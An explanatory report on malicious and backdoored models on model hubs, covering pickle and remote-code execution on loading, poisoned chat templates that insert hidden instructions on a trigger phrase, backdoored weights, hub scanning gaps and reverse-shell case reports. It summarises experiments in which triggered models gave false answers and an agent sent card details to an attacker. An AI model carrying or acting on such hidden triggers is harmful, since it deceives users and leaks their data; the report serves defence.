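# Malicious and Backdoored Pretrained Models on Model Hubs and Registries

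## What model hubs and registries do, and how their releases can cause harm

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that someone has already trained. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most people who build with AI download a pretrained one and either run it as it is or train it further for their own purpose. They usually get it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest, and others include ModelScope and Kaggle. Many organisations also keep an internal registry, a store of approved models that their teams and servers load from.

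Hubs resemble the public indexes from which programmers download software libraries, and attackers use the same tricks on them. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on loading models safely, mentions typosquatting, which means uploading under a name that differs from a famous one by a letter or so. A malicious model is a model repository built to harm its users. The harmful part may be in the code, the settings, or the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

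### From the author's machine to a product

When a university group finishes training a language model to answer questions about tenancy law, it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights with the files that a user needs to load them. The group must choose a serialization format for this, which determines how the model is written to a file and loaded again. For years the usual choice was pickle, Python's general object format. A pickle file is a small program that runs when someone loads it. The safetensors format stores only numbers and labels, with no instructions to run. People who run language models on their own computers often prefer GGUF, because a single file holds the weights, the settings and a chat template, which is a short script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads.

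The group uploads its checkpoint to a hub, where it becomes a repository with a name, a description page and a place in the search results. Some repositories also contain Python files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026), which examined five model-sharing platforms, explains that these files are needed because new designs often include parts, such as an unusual attention mechanism, that a settings file cannot describe. Without the author's code, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. To load such a model, the user sets a remote code flag, an option such as trust_remote_code that lets the repository's Python files run on the user's machine with the same privileges as any other Python program.

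The hub checks the files with a scanner, a tool that looks for signs of malicious code. Hugging Face uses ClamAV, a conventional virus scanner, and scanners written for pickle, according to Kellas and colleagues.

Suppose a housing-advice company now wants to use the model. Its developers could download it directly from the hub, but many companies use a mirror, a server inside the company network that copies files from the hub and distributes them. A mirror supplies whatever someone requests, whereas an internal registry should hold only what someone in the organisation has approved. A company's registry may run on the same system as the public hub, since Hugging Face also offers its platform to private teams, with single sign-on and audit logs.

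The company then acts as a fine-tuner, a person or organisation that trains a downloaded checkpoint further on its own data. Its data is a few thousand old advice letters. It may read the file with a restricted loader, which permits only a fixed list of operations. Training produces a new checkpoint with a new name, which the company registers and loads onto its servers. A tenant who types a question into the chat window sees no sign that the model began at a university.

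Attackers can introduce harmful code at several points on this route. An attacker can copy the university's model, add harmful code and upload the result as an improved version. An attacker who steals the group's login can replace the files in the genuine repository, which users trust because of its download count and the group's reputation. Tampering can also happen later, in a mirror, a registry or a cache, which is the local copy that a loading library keeps to avoid downloading twice. Siddiq and colleagues describe these scenarios and note that code in a poisoned cache can keep running without a network connection while the repository on the hub stays clean. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who published a model and that its files are unchanged. It helps against tampering between the publisher and the user, but does little against a malicious copy in the attacker's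 own account, because attackers can sign their own uploads.

### The scale and ownership of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's public *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of the hub's summer report. That is about 2,500 new models a day, too many for any staff to read through.

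In the same account, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories, or about 44,000, drew 99.2% of all downloads. A hub could cover nearly all downloads by watching those repositories much more closely than the rest. This would not help a developer who receives a link to an obscure repository from an attacker, since such an attack needs only one download.

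Popular models also have many derivatives. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reported from the hub's autumn survey that more than 170,000 models on the hub derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. A flaw in a widely used checkpoint can therefore spread to many models with different names.

Nvidia announced on 3 September that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the hub, and promised that it would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. The US Justice Department has since asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. On 4 December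 the deal still awaited regulators, with completion planned for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*. If the deal closes, Hugging Face would answer to Nvidia for what it hosts and takes down. Nvidia is also one of the hub's most prolific uploaders, having published more than 200 new model repositories in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻.

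### Code, settings and weights

Suppose a developer at the housing company loads a pickle file, and one of the instructions for rebuilding the weights calls the operating system and sends the machine's stored passwords to a stranger. The model may still work perfectly. Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found files of this kind on Hugging Face, with payloads that profile the system, steal credentials or open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The remote code flag can lead to the same result. For example, the call that loads DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese language model, runs an ordinary configuration script from the model's repository, but it would also run whatever script a malicious copy contained.

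Malicious settings cause harm by changing the text the model receives. A chat template, for example, normally formats the conversation by marking things like where the user's words begin. Someone could add a condition to the template so that whenever a conversation mentions a deposit, it inserts a hidden instruction to recommend a particular law firm. This attack doesn't alter the weights or steal passwords, and a tenant asking about a deposit would see the recommendation but not the instruction behind it.

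Backdoored weights, also called trojaned weights, behave normally until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates the backdoor. They then do what the attacker chose. Suppose the company also screens incoming messages for fraud with a downloaded model whose weights carry a backdoor meant to let through any message containing a certain misspelled street name. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wanted. If 1,000 fraudulent messages contain the misspelling and the filter passes 960 of them, the rate is 96%. The filter may score as well as a clean one on ordinary messages, so an accuracy test won't detect the backdoor unless the tester happens to include the trigger.

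Malicious code, chat templates and backdoors cause harm at different points as a model is shared and modified. Malicious code in a weights file harms whoever loads the file first, perhaps the registry's own import server. It often spreads no further, because a fine-tuner who saves a new checkpoint writes a new weights file. A malicious chat template tends to spread to the new model, since fine-tuners commonly copy the settings into the new repository unchanged. A backdoor is in the weights that fine-tuning adjusts, so whether it survives depends on the training. Converting the weights to safetensors removes executable instructions from the weights file, but does not remove a malicious template or a backdoor.

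### Losses as failures of control

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) proposed starting security analysis with the system, rather than with who might attack it and how, as is often done. Its method, STPA-Sec, adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from safety engineering. Analysts using STPA-Sec look for the structure that let the system drift into a vulnerable state, rather than treating the attacker who exploited that state as the cause of the loss. This approach is practical for a hub's operator, who cannot eliminate attackers but can change how the hub works.

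*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts STPA with older methods that break a system into parts, estimate each part's chance of failure and combine the estimates. Those methods work for problems like a corroding tank, but they do badly when every part meets its specification and an accident results from how the parts interact. In one of the handbook's examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When a ferry service in Washington state carried the cars, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, although no part of any car had failed. A malicious model can pass through a hub in much the same way. The scanner correctly reports that the file matches none of its patterns, the storage system returns the exact bytes, and the loader carries out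 the file's instructions, which steal the user's passwords.

STPA describes systems as control loops. A controller is a person, organisation or program that keeps a process within limits. The handbook's example is air traffic control, which exists because airlines that chose their own times and routes might all try to land at Heathrow at five o'clock. Control actions are the controller's commands, and feedback is information about their effects.

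A controller also needs a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. If that model is wrong, a correct rule can still cause an accident. In the handbook's example of the Mars Polar Lander, the software correctly had a rule to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft landed. But the landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, so the software registered a touchdown and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

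An unsafe control action is a controller's decision, omission or delay that leads to harm under some conditions. STPA sorts these into four types. The controller may fail to take a needed action, or take a harmful one. It may take a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also stop a continuing action too soon or keep it up too long.

### A model hub as a controller

The handbook's opening examples come mostly from aircraft and spacecraft, so a hub needs its own analysis. STPA begins by identifying the losses to prevent. For a hub, the obvious ones are an attacker's code running on a user's machine and a product behaving as an attacker chose. The list should also include users losing a sound model they depend on, because otherwise a hub that deleted everything would count as perfectly safe.

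A hub is in a vulnerable state whenever a harmful repository is available under a name that people have reason to trust. It is also in a vulnerable state, though a less visible one, when people keep using copies of a model that the hub has removed.

A hub has five main control actions. It accepts files from uploaders, lists repositories in search results and rankings, flags files with warnings, serves files to anyone who requests them, and withdraws repositories. Hubs use these powers with some discretion. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October 2026 the company took down a version of the language model GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised for offensive hacking. A second version by the same uploader, also with its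 safeguards removed, stayed up behind a page on which users must accept conditions. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others. Such a model does what its downloader wants, so it is a danger to third parties but not a malicious model. However, the same office decides whether to withdraw either kind of model, and outsiders cannot easily predict its decisions.

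The hub gets feedback from scan results, user complaints, security researchers' reports and its own download counts. It gets little information about what happens on a user's machine after the download, which is where the harm occurs. The handbook describes a similar lack of feedback in a university's flight simulator. Pilots kept breaking the simulator's brake pedals, though the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose as a plane comes to a stop, and without that cue the pilots pressed harder and longer. Adding the cue was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

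Crossing the five actions with the four types gives the following list. The entries are possibilities for a hub's operators to guard against.

| Control action | Missing when needed | Harmful when taken | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Hub rejects the clean replacement for a bad file | Hub stores a malicious file | Hub takes new files for a trusted name before confirming who sent them | Does not apply: acceptance happens at one moment |
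| List | Search omits the original, so users find only a copy | Search shows a lookalike beside the original | Listing appears before the scan has finished | Recommendation stays up after a report of harm |
| Flag | Malicious file carries no warning | Warning on a harmless file teaches users to ignore warnings | Warning appears after most users have downloaded | Warning vanishes after a cosmetic change to the file |
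| Serve | Outage sends users to an unofficial copy | Hub delivers a malicious file | New version goes out before its scan | Name still works after its owner has changed |
| Withdraw | Known malicious model stays up | Hub removes a sound model that products rely on | Removal comes days after the report | Ban lapses and the same files return |

A hub can release a malicious file because it treats a file as safe when its scanner has found nothing. Scanners can miss malicious code in pickle files because, as Kellas and colleagues explain, they check for a list of forbidden functions and miss those that are not on the list. Scanners are even less able to detect backdoored weights in a data-only file, which contains no malicious code to find. A hub can therefore serve only files that pass the scan, without exception, and still deliver a backdoored model.

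A missing warning may come from the same false belief, or from the scanner's threshold, because a stricter scanner also warns about more harmless files. Kellas and colleagues describe a model for recognising names in English text, with over a million downloads, that Hugging Face's scanner marked as suspicious. They read through the model's operations and the source code of its library and found it benign. Few users will do that work, and someone who has clicked past several such warnings has little reason to stop at the next. Hugging Face displays the warning on the repository's web page, and a warning shown only there has no effect when a script loads the model on a server without anyone viewing the page.

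By the time a hub removes a malicious model, many machines may already have downloaded it. The hub's listing in late October credited Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with 7.52 million downloads. That averages about 4,000 an hour even if the count covers the whole period since the model's last update in mid-August, though some of these downloads are the same machines fetching the same files again. If someone replaced the files in a repository that popular and the hub took a day to respond, it could serve the malicious version nearly 100,000 times. Removing the files then would stop new downloads but would not delete existing copies.

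Continued use of a name after its owner has changed is the hardest of the four to notice, because nothing changes on the user's side. Scripts and tutorials usually refer to a model by its author's name and the model's name. If the university group closes its account and the hub later lets a stranger register the old name, those scripts may start fetching the stranger's files. A hijacked account has the same effect, except that the hub's records still show the rightful owner. In both cases, serving the files was safe at first and became unsafe when control of the name changed but the hub's process model did not.

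STPA identifies ways in which control can fail but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Leveson and Thomas, who are among its developers, report that in comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that the older methods found, and many more. Even if they are right, we would still have to measure how many of the three million models on a hub are malicious and how often a scanner misses one.

### The internal registry as a second controller

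A company's internal registry works like a public hub on a smaller scale. Its staff admit a model, mark it as approved, serve it to the company's machines and eventually retire it. In principle, a malicious model must therefore get past both the hub and the registry. How much protection the registry adds depends on where its staff get their information about the model.

Suppose the hub's scanner misses one malicious file in ten. The chance that a malicious file gets past both the hub and the registry is that one in ten multiplied by the chance that the registry misses a file the hub has missed. If the registry runs an independent check that also misses one in ten, the result is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred. If the registry runs the same scanner with the same rules, it misses every file the hub missed, so the result stays at one in ten. The result is also one in ten if the registry's staff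 simply read the hub's verdict off the web page, with the added drawback that they now have a record of approval to point to.

Siddiq and colleagues describe a circle of assumptions about safety. Users trust the platform's defaults and take download counts as a sign of quality. Platforms trust contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform to isolate and verify code. A company's internal registry adds another party, and employees who fine-tune models trust it most because the model now comes from a colleague's server and is labeled "approved".

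A hub and a registry may also stop serving a model at different times. If the housing company's registry imports a backdoored model on Monday, a researcher reports it on Thursday, and the hub withdraws it on Friday, the hub has acted fairly fast. But the withdrawal affects only the hub's own servers, and the registry will keep serving the approved copy until someone at the company learns of it. If the fine-tuner has trained on the model in the meantime, the derived checkpoint has a different name and different weights, so searching the registry for the withdrawn model's name or the fingerprint of its weights file will not find it. To find it, the company needs a record of which model each checkpoint came from.

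A mirror that follows the hub automatically may pick up a correction within minutes, but it picks up a hijacked update just as quickly. A registry that keeps one fixed version is safe from later changes to what the model's name points to, but it also misses later fixes and withdrawals. A company can keep the fixed version and still learn of problems with it, for instance by subscribing to security reports and checking its stored models against them. This works only if the company knows where its copies and the models derived from them are.

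## How loading a model can run hidden code or add hidden instructions

A loader turns a model file into a working model in memory. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the file formats of five popular machine-learning frameworks by whether each file contains the whole model or only its weights, and whether it describes the model with code or with data. A file with only weights is safer to load, but the user must get the code for the model's architecture elsewhere, and that code may be malicious too.

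### The pickle machine

A pickle file stores a model as a series of instructions (opcodes) for rebuilding it. Python's pickle module includes a small interpreter, the pickle machine, which runs these opcodes one at a time. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. At the STOP opcode, it returns the top item as the loaded object.

Most opcodes do routine work, such as adding a number or putting an item in a list. The GLOBAL opcode imports a Python function or class by name, and REDUCE calls it. The table below shows the steps in a harmless file that calls Python's print function while building a dictionary, Python's structure for labelled values.

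| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top at the right |
|---|---|---|
| EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | {} |
| Text "note" | Adds the text | {}, "note" |
| GLOBAL print | Imports Python's print function | {}, "note", print |
| Text "hello" | Adds the text | {}, "note", print, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | {}, "note", print, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Calls print with "hello" and adds the result | {}, "note", None |
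| SETITEM | Puts the result in the dictionary under "note" | {"note": None} |
| STOP | Returns the dictionary | |

When Python reaches the REDUCE instruction, it calls the print function and "hello" appears on the screen. The function returns None, Python's value for "nothing", which becomes part of the loaded object. A user who inspected the dictionary might wonder about that entry. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a guide for the hub's users, gives an example that leaves no such trace. The altered file prints a message and then returns exactly the text its author had saved.

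An attacker would instead name a function that comes with Python and runs operating-system commands, or one that runs text as Python code. A pickle file can contain only a function's name, not its code, but this gives little protection because the file can pass a whole program, as text, to a function that runs it.

*Never a dill moment* (2021), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that the pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It can still be dangerous because the functions it calls have all of these. Even importing a module without calling anything in it can do harm, because Python runs a module's code when it first imports it.

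*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky opcodes into those that import, those that invoke and those that alter an existing object. A genuine file alters an object whenever it adds an item to a list, but the opcodes that do this can also change Python objects outside the model, including a table that determines what some later instructions import.

### Why genuine models call functions

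The dangers of pickle have been publicly known since 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues, and Python's official *pickle* documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust." Removing the GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes would end the problem, but legitimate models depend on them.

Python saves classes and functions by name. If a developer saves an object of a class called Model, the file contains the object's values, the name Model and the name of the library that defines it. The loader must then import the class definition from that library. This lets developers fix a bug in the class and still load files they saved earlier.

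Some objects also need a function call to rebuild them. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library that reads its tensors, the grids of numbers that make up a model's weights, from a separate file. When Python saves one of these tensor objects, it runs the object's \_\_reduce\_\_ method, which returns a function for reading the weights and the name of the file to read. Python writes both into the pickle file, and the pickle machine calls the function when it loads the file. A call that steals passwords uses the same two opcodes with a different function name and different arguments.

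Such a call runs before the weights are used because of how PyTorch, the most common framework for building these models, saves a checkpoint. The checkpoint is an archive. One file in it, data.pkl, contains the pickled object without its stored numbers, which are in separate files. The loader finds data.pkl, and the pickle machine runs it to rebuild the model. The weights are used only later, when someone gives the model an input.

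A payload in data.pkl runs during loading, before anyone can test the model, so a developer who loads a file just to see what it contains has already run the attacker's code. The pickle virtual machine executes each opcode as it reads it, so if loading stops with an error because the file is damaged further on, any calls before the damage have already run.

Code that runs during loading can also change the model. Trail of Bits notes that it could do so based on the time of day, the computer's name or its language settings. The same file might therefore produce a model that behaves well on a tester's machine and badly on a customer's.

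Trail of Bits reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021 and recommended a safer format. The maintainers said they would consider adding warnings and that users were responsible for making sure a model was trustworthy. PyTorch has since made a restricted loader its default.

### Keras layers and TensorFlow graphs

Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as an archive containing a description of its layers in JSON, a text format for structured data. For a standard layer, the description needs only the layer's type and settings. CERT/CC, which publishes notes on software flaws, explains that developers can also add a Lambda layer, which contains their own Python function. A model that estimates rents might use one to convert weekly amounts to monthly ones.

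Keras can save this function in the file as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code. According to Digregorio and colleagues, if the loader accepts Lambda layers, the bytecode runs during loading, whether it is harmless or malicious. Keras's safe mode blocks such layers by default, but Digregorio and colleagues found several ways around it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), an entry in a Spanish database of software flaws, records another.

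A model description in JSON can be dangerous even though JSON itself has no instructions to run. When Keras reads a layer's name from the file, it imports the Python object with that name. Unless Keras strictly checks which names are allowed, this import works like the GLOBAL instruction in a pickle file.

TensorFlow, a framework from Google, can save models in a format called SavedModel, which doesn't need the author's Python code. The format stores a computation graph, which records the model's operations and how results pass between them. Most operations are mathematical, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, but a graph can also include TensorFlow operations that read files, write files and communicate over a network. TensorFlow's security policy describes models as programs and equates using an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

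Scanners can easily recognise an operation called ReadFile, so *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) used a system of AI agents to search TensorFlow for less obvious operations that an attacker could misuse to handle files or network traffic. Some of these are meant for debugging or printing. The search covered only operations that TensorFlow saves in the model file, because anything that exists only in the developer's own program would never reach the victim. The paper demonstrates two attacks built from the operations it found.

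Attacks through a SavedModel graph run later than attacks through pickle. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested a monitoring tool on four published SavedModel attacks, one of which reads a private key from the user's disk and sends it to a remote server. The tool detected all four at inference, when the model processes an input. A registry that loads a new SavedModel on an isolated machine and watches for odd behaviour would miss such attacks unless it also ran the model.

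ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph. External libraries can extend its operators, but they otherwise come from a limited, predefined list, so Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution through ONNX unlikely. Kellas and colleagues report that both ONNX and SavedModel permit operations an attacker could abuse in particular settings, but they knew of no real attack that had used either format.

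### Python files in the repository

New architectures often come with Python files because a settings file cannot describe a part that the loading library lacks. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of a new positional encoding, the part of a language model that represents word order.

When a user sets the remote code flag, Hugging Face's transformers library downloads the repository's Python files and imports those with certain names, such as those beginning with "modeling_". Importing a Python file runs it. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, also imports a file from the repository, called hubconf.py.

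That file can import others, so a careful user has to read everything it leads to. Siddiq and colleagues automated this step in their survey by starting with the files the library imports first and tracing which others these could reach. They did this because many repositories also contain old scripts that never run.

Storing the weights in safetensors does not help here, because the harmful code is in another file. Reading the code once may not be enough either, because the next load can fetch new code under the same name unless the user pins a particular version of the repository.

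GGUF avoids this problem by leaving out the architecture's code. A GGUF file names its architecture, for example "llama", and the program that runs the model must already contain the code for it. Users of a new architecture must therefore wait until someone adds it to that program. ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, mentions a possible future extension that would remove the wait by putting a computation graph in the file. GGUF's safety would then depend, like ONNX's, on which operations the graph could contain.

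### Chat templates

GGUF files contain one kind of program, the chat template. Each model comes with its own because model families use different markers to separate messages. Most templates use Jinja2, a language for generating documents, which has conditions, loops and ways to search and edit text. The inference engine, the program that runs the model, applies the template before each reply.

In 2024, a researcher disclosed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, that let a template in a model file run Python code on the user's machine. The package's developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that engines written in C++ use a restricted form of Jinja2 that does not run on Python, so the usual ways of reaching the operating system fail. Düzgün also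 notes that models in safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template in a separate file.

A poisoned template doesn't need to reach the operating system, because it can do its harm by adding an instruction that the user never sees. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the attack for a conversation *m* whose latest user message is *u*. The original template *T* turns the conversation into the text *T(m)*. The poisoned template *T′* has a trigger phrase and a hidden instruction:

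- If *u* contains the trigger, *T′(m)* = the hidden instruction followed by *T(m)*.
- Otherwise, *T′(m)* = *T(m)*.

The altered template puts the hidden instruction where a developer's instructions normally go, ahead of any the developer wrote. Models are trained to give instructions in this position priority over what users write. When the trigger is absent, the altered template produces the same text as the original, so tests with ordinary messages can't reveal the difference. The added logic takes fewer than ten lines, in a template that may have hundreds.

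The attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway, such as "deposit" in the housing company's case, and then needs no further contact with them.

### Experiments with poisoned templates

Fogel and colleagues at the AI security company Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the clean or the poisoned template with or without the trigger. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers.

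Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the poisoned template and the trigger were used together. Either one alone changed it by less than two percentage points on average. Some errors were easy to notice, as when Llama-3.1-8B gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. Others were not easy to notice, as when the same model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

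Larger models in the same family usually followed the hidden instruction more faithfully. With the trigger present, the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, answered 19% of the questions correctly, while the largest, with 70 billion, answered 0.2% correctly. Qwen3-4B was an exception and still answered 68% correctly. Fogel and colleagues suspect that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit, but they did not establish the cause. The newest models they tested date from 2025. If their suspicion is right, the more capable models that people download now will be more vulnerable.

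In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web link, and the trigger was "include references if relevant". The models included the link in 90% of triggered answers when it was meant to be visible, 81% when it was meant to go in a comment that a web page would not display, and 67% when it had to be written in Base64, an encoding that disguises text as a string of letters and digits. None of the models included the link in the other three conditions.

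Fogel and colleagues tested all 18 models on the engine llama.cpp, but only three of them on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang too. For those three models, success rates differed by less than 5% on average between engines. One would expect similar results, because each engine applies the same template and gives the model the same text.

Hidden instructions can do more damage when the model controls an agent, a system that takes actions such as sending emails or running commands. Fogel and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas like banking and travel, to test whether a poisoned template could make an agent carry out an attacker's task. The attack succeeded in 61% of runs that included the trigger with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, and in less than 1% of runs without the trigger.

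The rate for Qwen3-8B was only 19%. The model often reached its output limit while still reasoning, or considered only the user's request. Fogel and colleagues call this an artefact of how the model reasons, not a safety property. That description fits the runs that were cut short, but when the model considered only the user's request, it in effect resisted the attack.

The usual defences for agents separate the user's request from instructions that an attacker has planted in web pages or emails. They worked badly against poisoned templates, which place the attacker's instruction among the developer's own. Three of the four defences tested had little or no effect. The fourth, which adds a warning to the prompt, cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36% on a second benchmark, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

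In a small demonstration, the trigger was the wording of a fake shop's checkout form, so the user did not have to type anything in particular. In all four trials with this trigger, a web-browsing agent sent the customer's fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three other trials, the agent never reached the checkout and sent nothing.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned GGUF models to Hugging Face, then deleted them after the hub's scans finished without a warning. They published a screenshot of one clean result, for a modified copy of Microsoft's Phi-4. The scans looked for known malware, unsafe pickle code and flaws in binary files, so they missed the poisoned templates, which are ordinary text that uses ordinary Jinja2 features. There were too few uploads to estimate how often the scans miss such models.

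Hugging Face told the researchers in June 2025 that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, an application for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. PyTorch's maintainers had said much the same about pickle four years earlier. Templates are easier to review than weights because they are readable text. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the template in a downloaded file with the developer's published version. But many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so a difference does not prove an attack.

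The hub is in a better position to check chat templates. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, by Fogel and colleagues' count. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 working weeks, then read only new ones. Automated rules could flag templates that search for a phrase in the user's message and then insert an instruction. These rules would have caught the researchers' own samples, but an attacker who expected such checks could disguise the logic.

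*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) extends the threat to the configuration files and wrapper programs that also shape a model's prompt. In its attack, only someone with the attacker's secret can trigger the hidden behaviour. Testers might type "please answer precisely" by chance but are very unlikely to guess a well-chosen secret.

### The layout of a GGUF file

A GGUF file begins with a header that identifies the format and gives the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata comes next and includes the model's settings, vocabulary and chat template. A table then lists each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and offset from the start of the data section. A few bytes of padding align the start of the data section, by default to a multiple of 32 bytes, and the weights fill the rest of the file.

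To load a tensor, the engine goes to the position in the table and reads as many bytes as the tensor's dimensions and number type require. It doesn't read the file through to the end. The model's data therefore ends at this point:

end of model data = start of data section + largest value of (offset + size)

Suppose the header, metadata and table take up 1,000,010 bytes. The data section starts at the next multiple of 32, which is 1,000,032. If the last tensor has an offset of 4,000,000,000 and a size of 50,000,000 bytes, the model's data ends at byte 4,051,000,032. A file of 4,053,000,032 bytes then has 2 million bytes that no engine reads. The model loads without a warning and gives the same answers as it would without them. A scanner can find the surplus by subtracting the end of the data from the file size, without running anything.

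Pickle files can also carry unread bytes, because Python ignores anything after the pickled object. The safetensors loader, by contrast, rejects a file if its tensors do not fill it exactly, according to Düzgün. Unread bytes do no harm until something else extracts and runs them, as in the Mir2k campaign of November 2026, which combined such bytes with a poisoned template.

### What each format can run

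The table below compares the formats and the files that accompany them. It covers only code and templates. Any of these formats can also carry backdoored weights, which need no code.

| Format or file | What it can run | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, without a restricted loader | Any Python function that the machine can import | During loading |
| Keras file, with Lambda layers allowed | Python code saved in a layer | During loading, and when the model uses the layer |
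| TensorFlow SavedModel | TensorFlow operations, including some for files and networks | When the model processes an input |
| ONNX | Operators from a limited list, plus any from added libraries | When the model processes an input |
| Repository's Python files, with the remote code flag set | Any Python code | During loading, and when the model uses them |
| Chat template, in a GGUF file or a separate file | Template logic that can change the prompt, but cannot reach the operating system if the engine restricts it properly | Before each reply |
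| GGUF weights and any bytes after them | Nothing | Never |
| Safetensors | Nothing | Never |

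## Malicious models found on public hubs: the case reports

Most of what is publicly known about attacks through model hubs comes from blog posts by security researchers. A researcher finds a suspicious repository, works out what its files do, reports it to the hub and publishes the details. The early posts concern pickle files, but by late 2026 attackers were also using remote code, chat templates and plain scripts.

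### Reverse shells in pickle files, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024 the software company JFrog scanned Hugging Face for models containing known exploits and flagged about 100, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. JFrog wrote most about baller423/goober2, a PyTorch file that opened a reverse shell when loaded. The shell connected to an address on a South Korean research network, which made JFrog suspect that the uploader was a researcher. When JFrog loaded the file on a decoy machine, the connection opened but nobody sent a command. Some of the 100 models may therefore have been tests by people who meant no harm, although a working reverse shell on a public hub is dangerous whatever its author intended.

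In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two more models on the hub that opened reverse shells. It named the malware "nullifAI", according to the German news report *Hugging Face* from heise online. The uploader had compressed the files with 7z instead of the ZIP format PyTorch expects, so PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open them and a victim would have had to unpack them first. The pickle data broke off just after the payload, which ran before loading failed. The hub's pickle scanner had not flagged either file. Hugging Face removed both within a day of hearing about them. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than a real attack.

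Rapid7, another security company, found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to deliver remote access trojans, which let an attacker control a machine from afar.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) is the finder's own account of a case from March 2026. The repository, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, had a settings file describing a Qwen2 language model with 24 layers. Its weights file should have been hundreds of megabytes but was only 10.2 kilobytes. It contained only a plain-text command that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The uploader had packed the file in an old TAR-based PyTorch format. PyTorch could still open this format, but the finder believes the hub's scanners could not. Every scanner either reported no issue or still had the file in its queue.

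The repository was up for three days and had 108 downloads when the finder reported it. Hugging Face then removed it. The upload may have been a trial run, since the uploader put "testing" in the account's name, chose a model name that nobody looking for Qwen2 would search for, and made 12 commits in two short sessions. Some of the downloads may have been the uploader's own.

### The fake OpenAI repository, May 2026

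In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, a repository with a similar name, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains how the malware worked.

The attacker copied OpenAI's description page almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but changed the instructions to tell users to download the repository and run a script (start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and macOS). The attack therefore did not depend on pickle, the remote code flag or a flaw in any loader.

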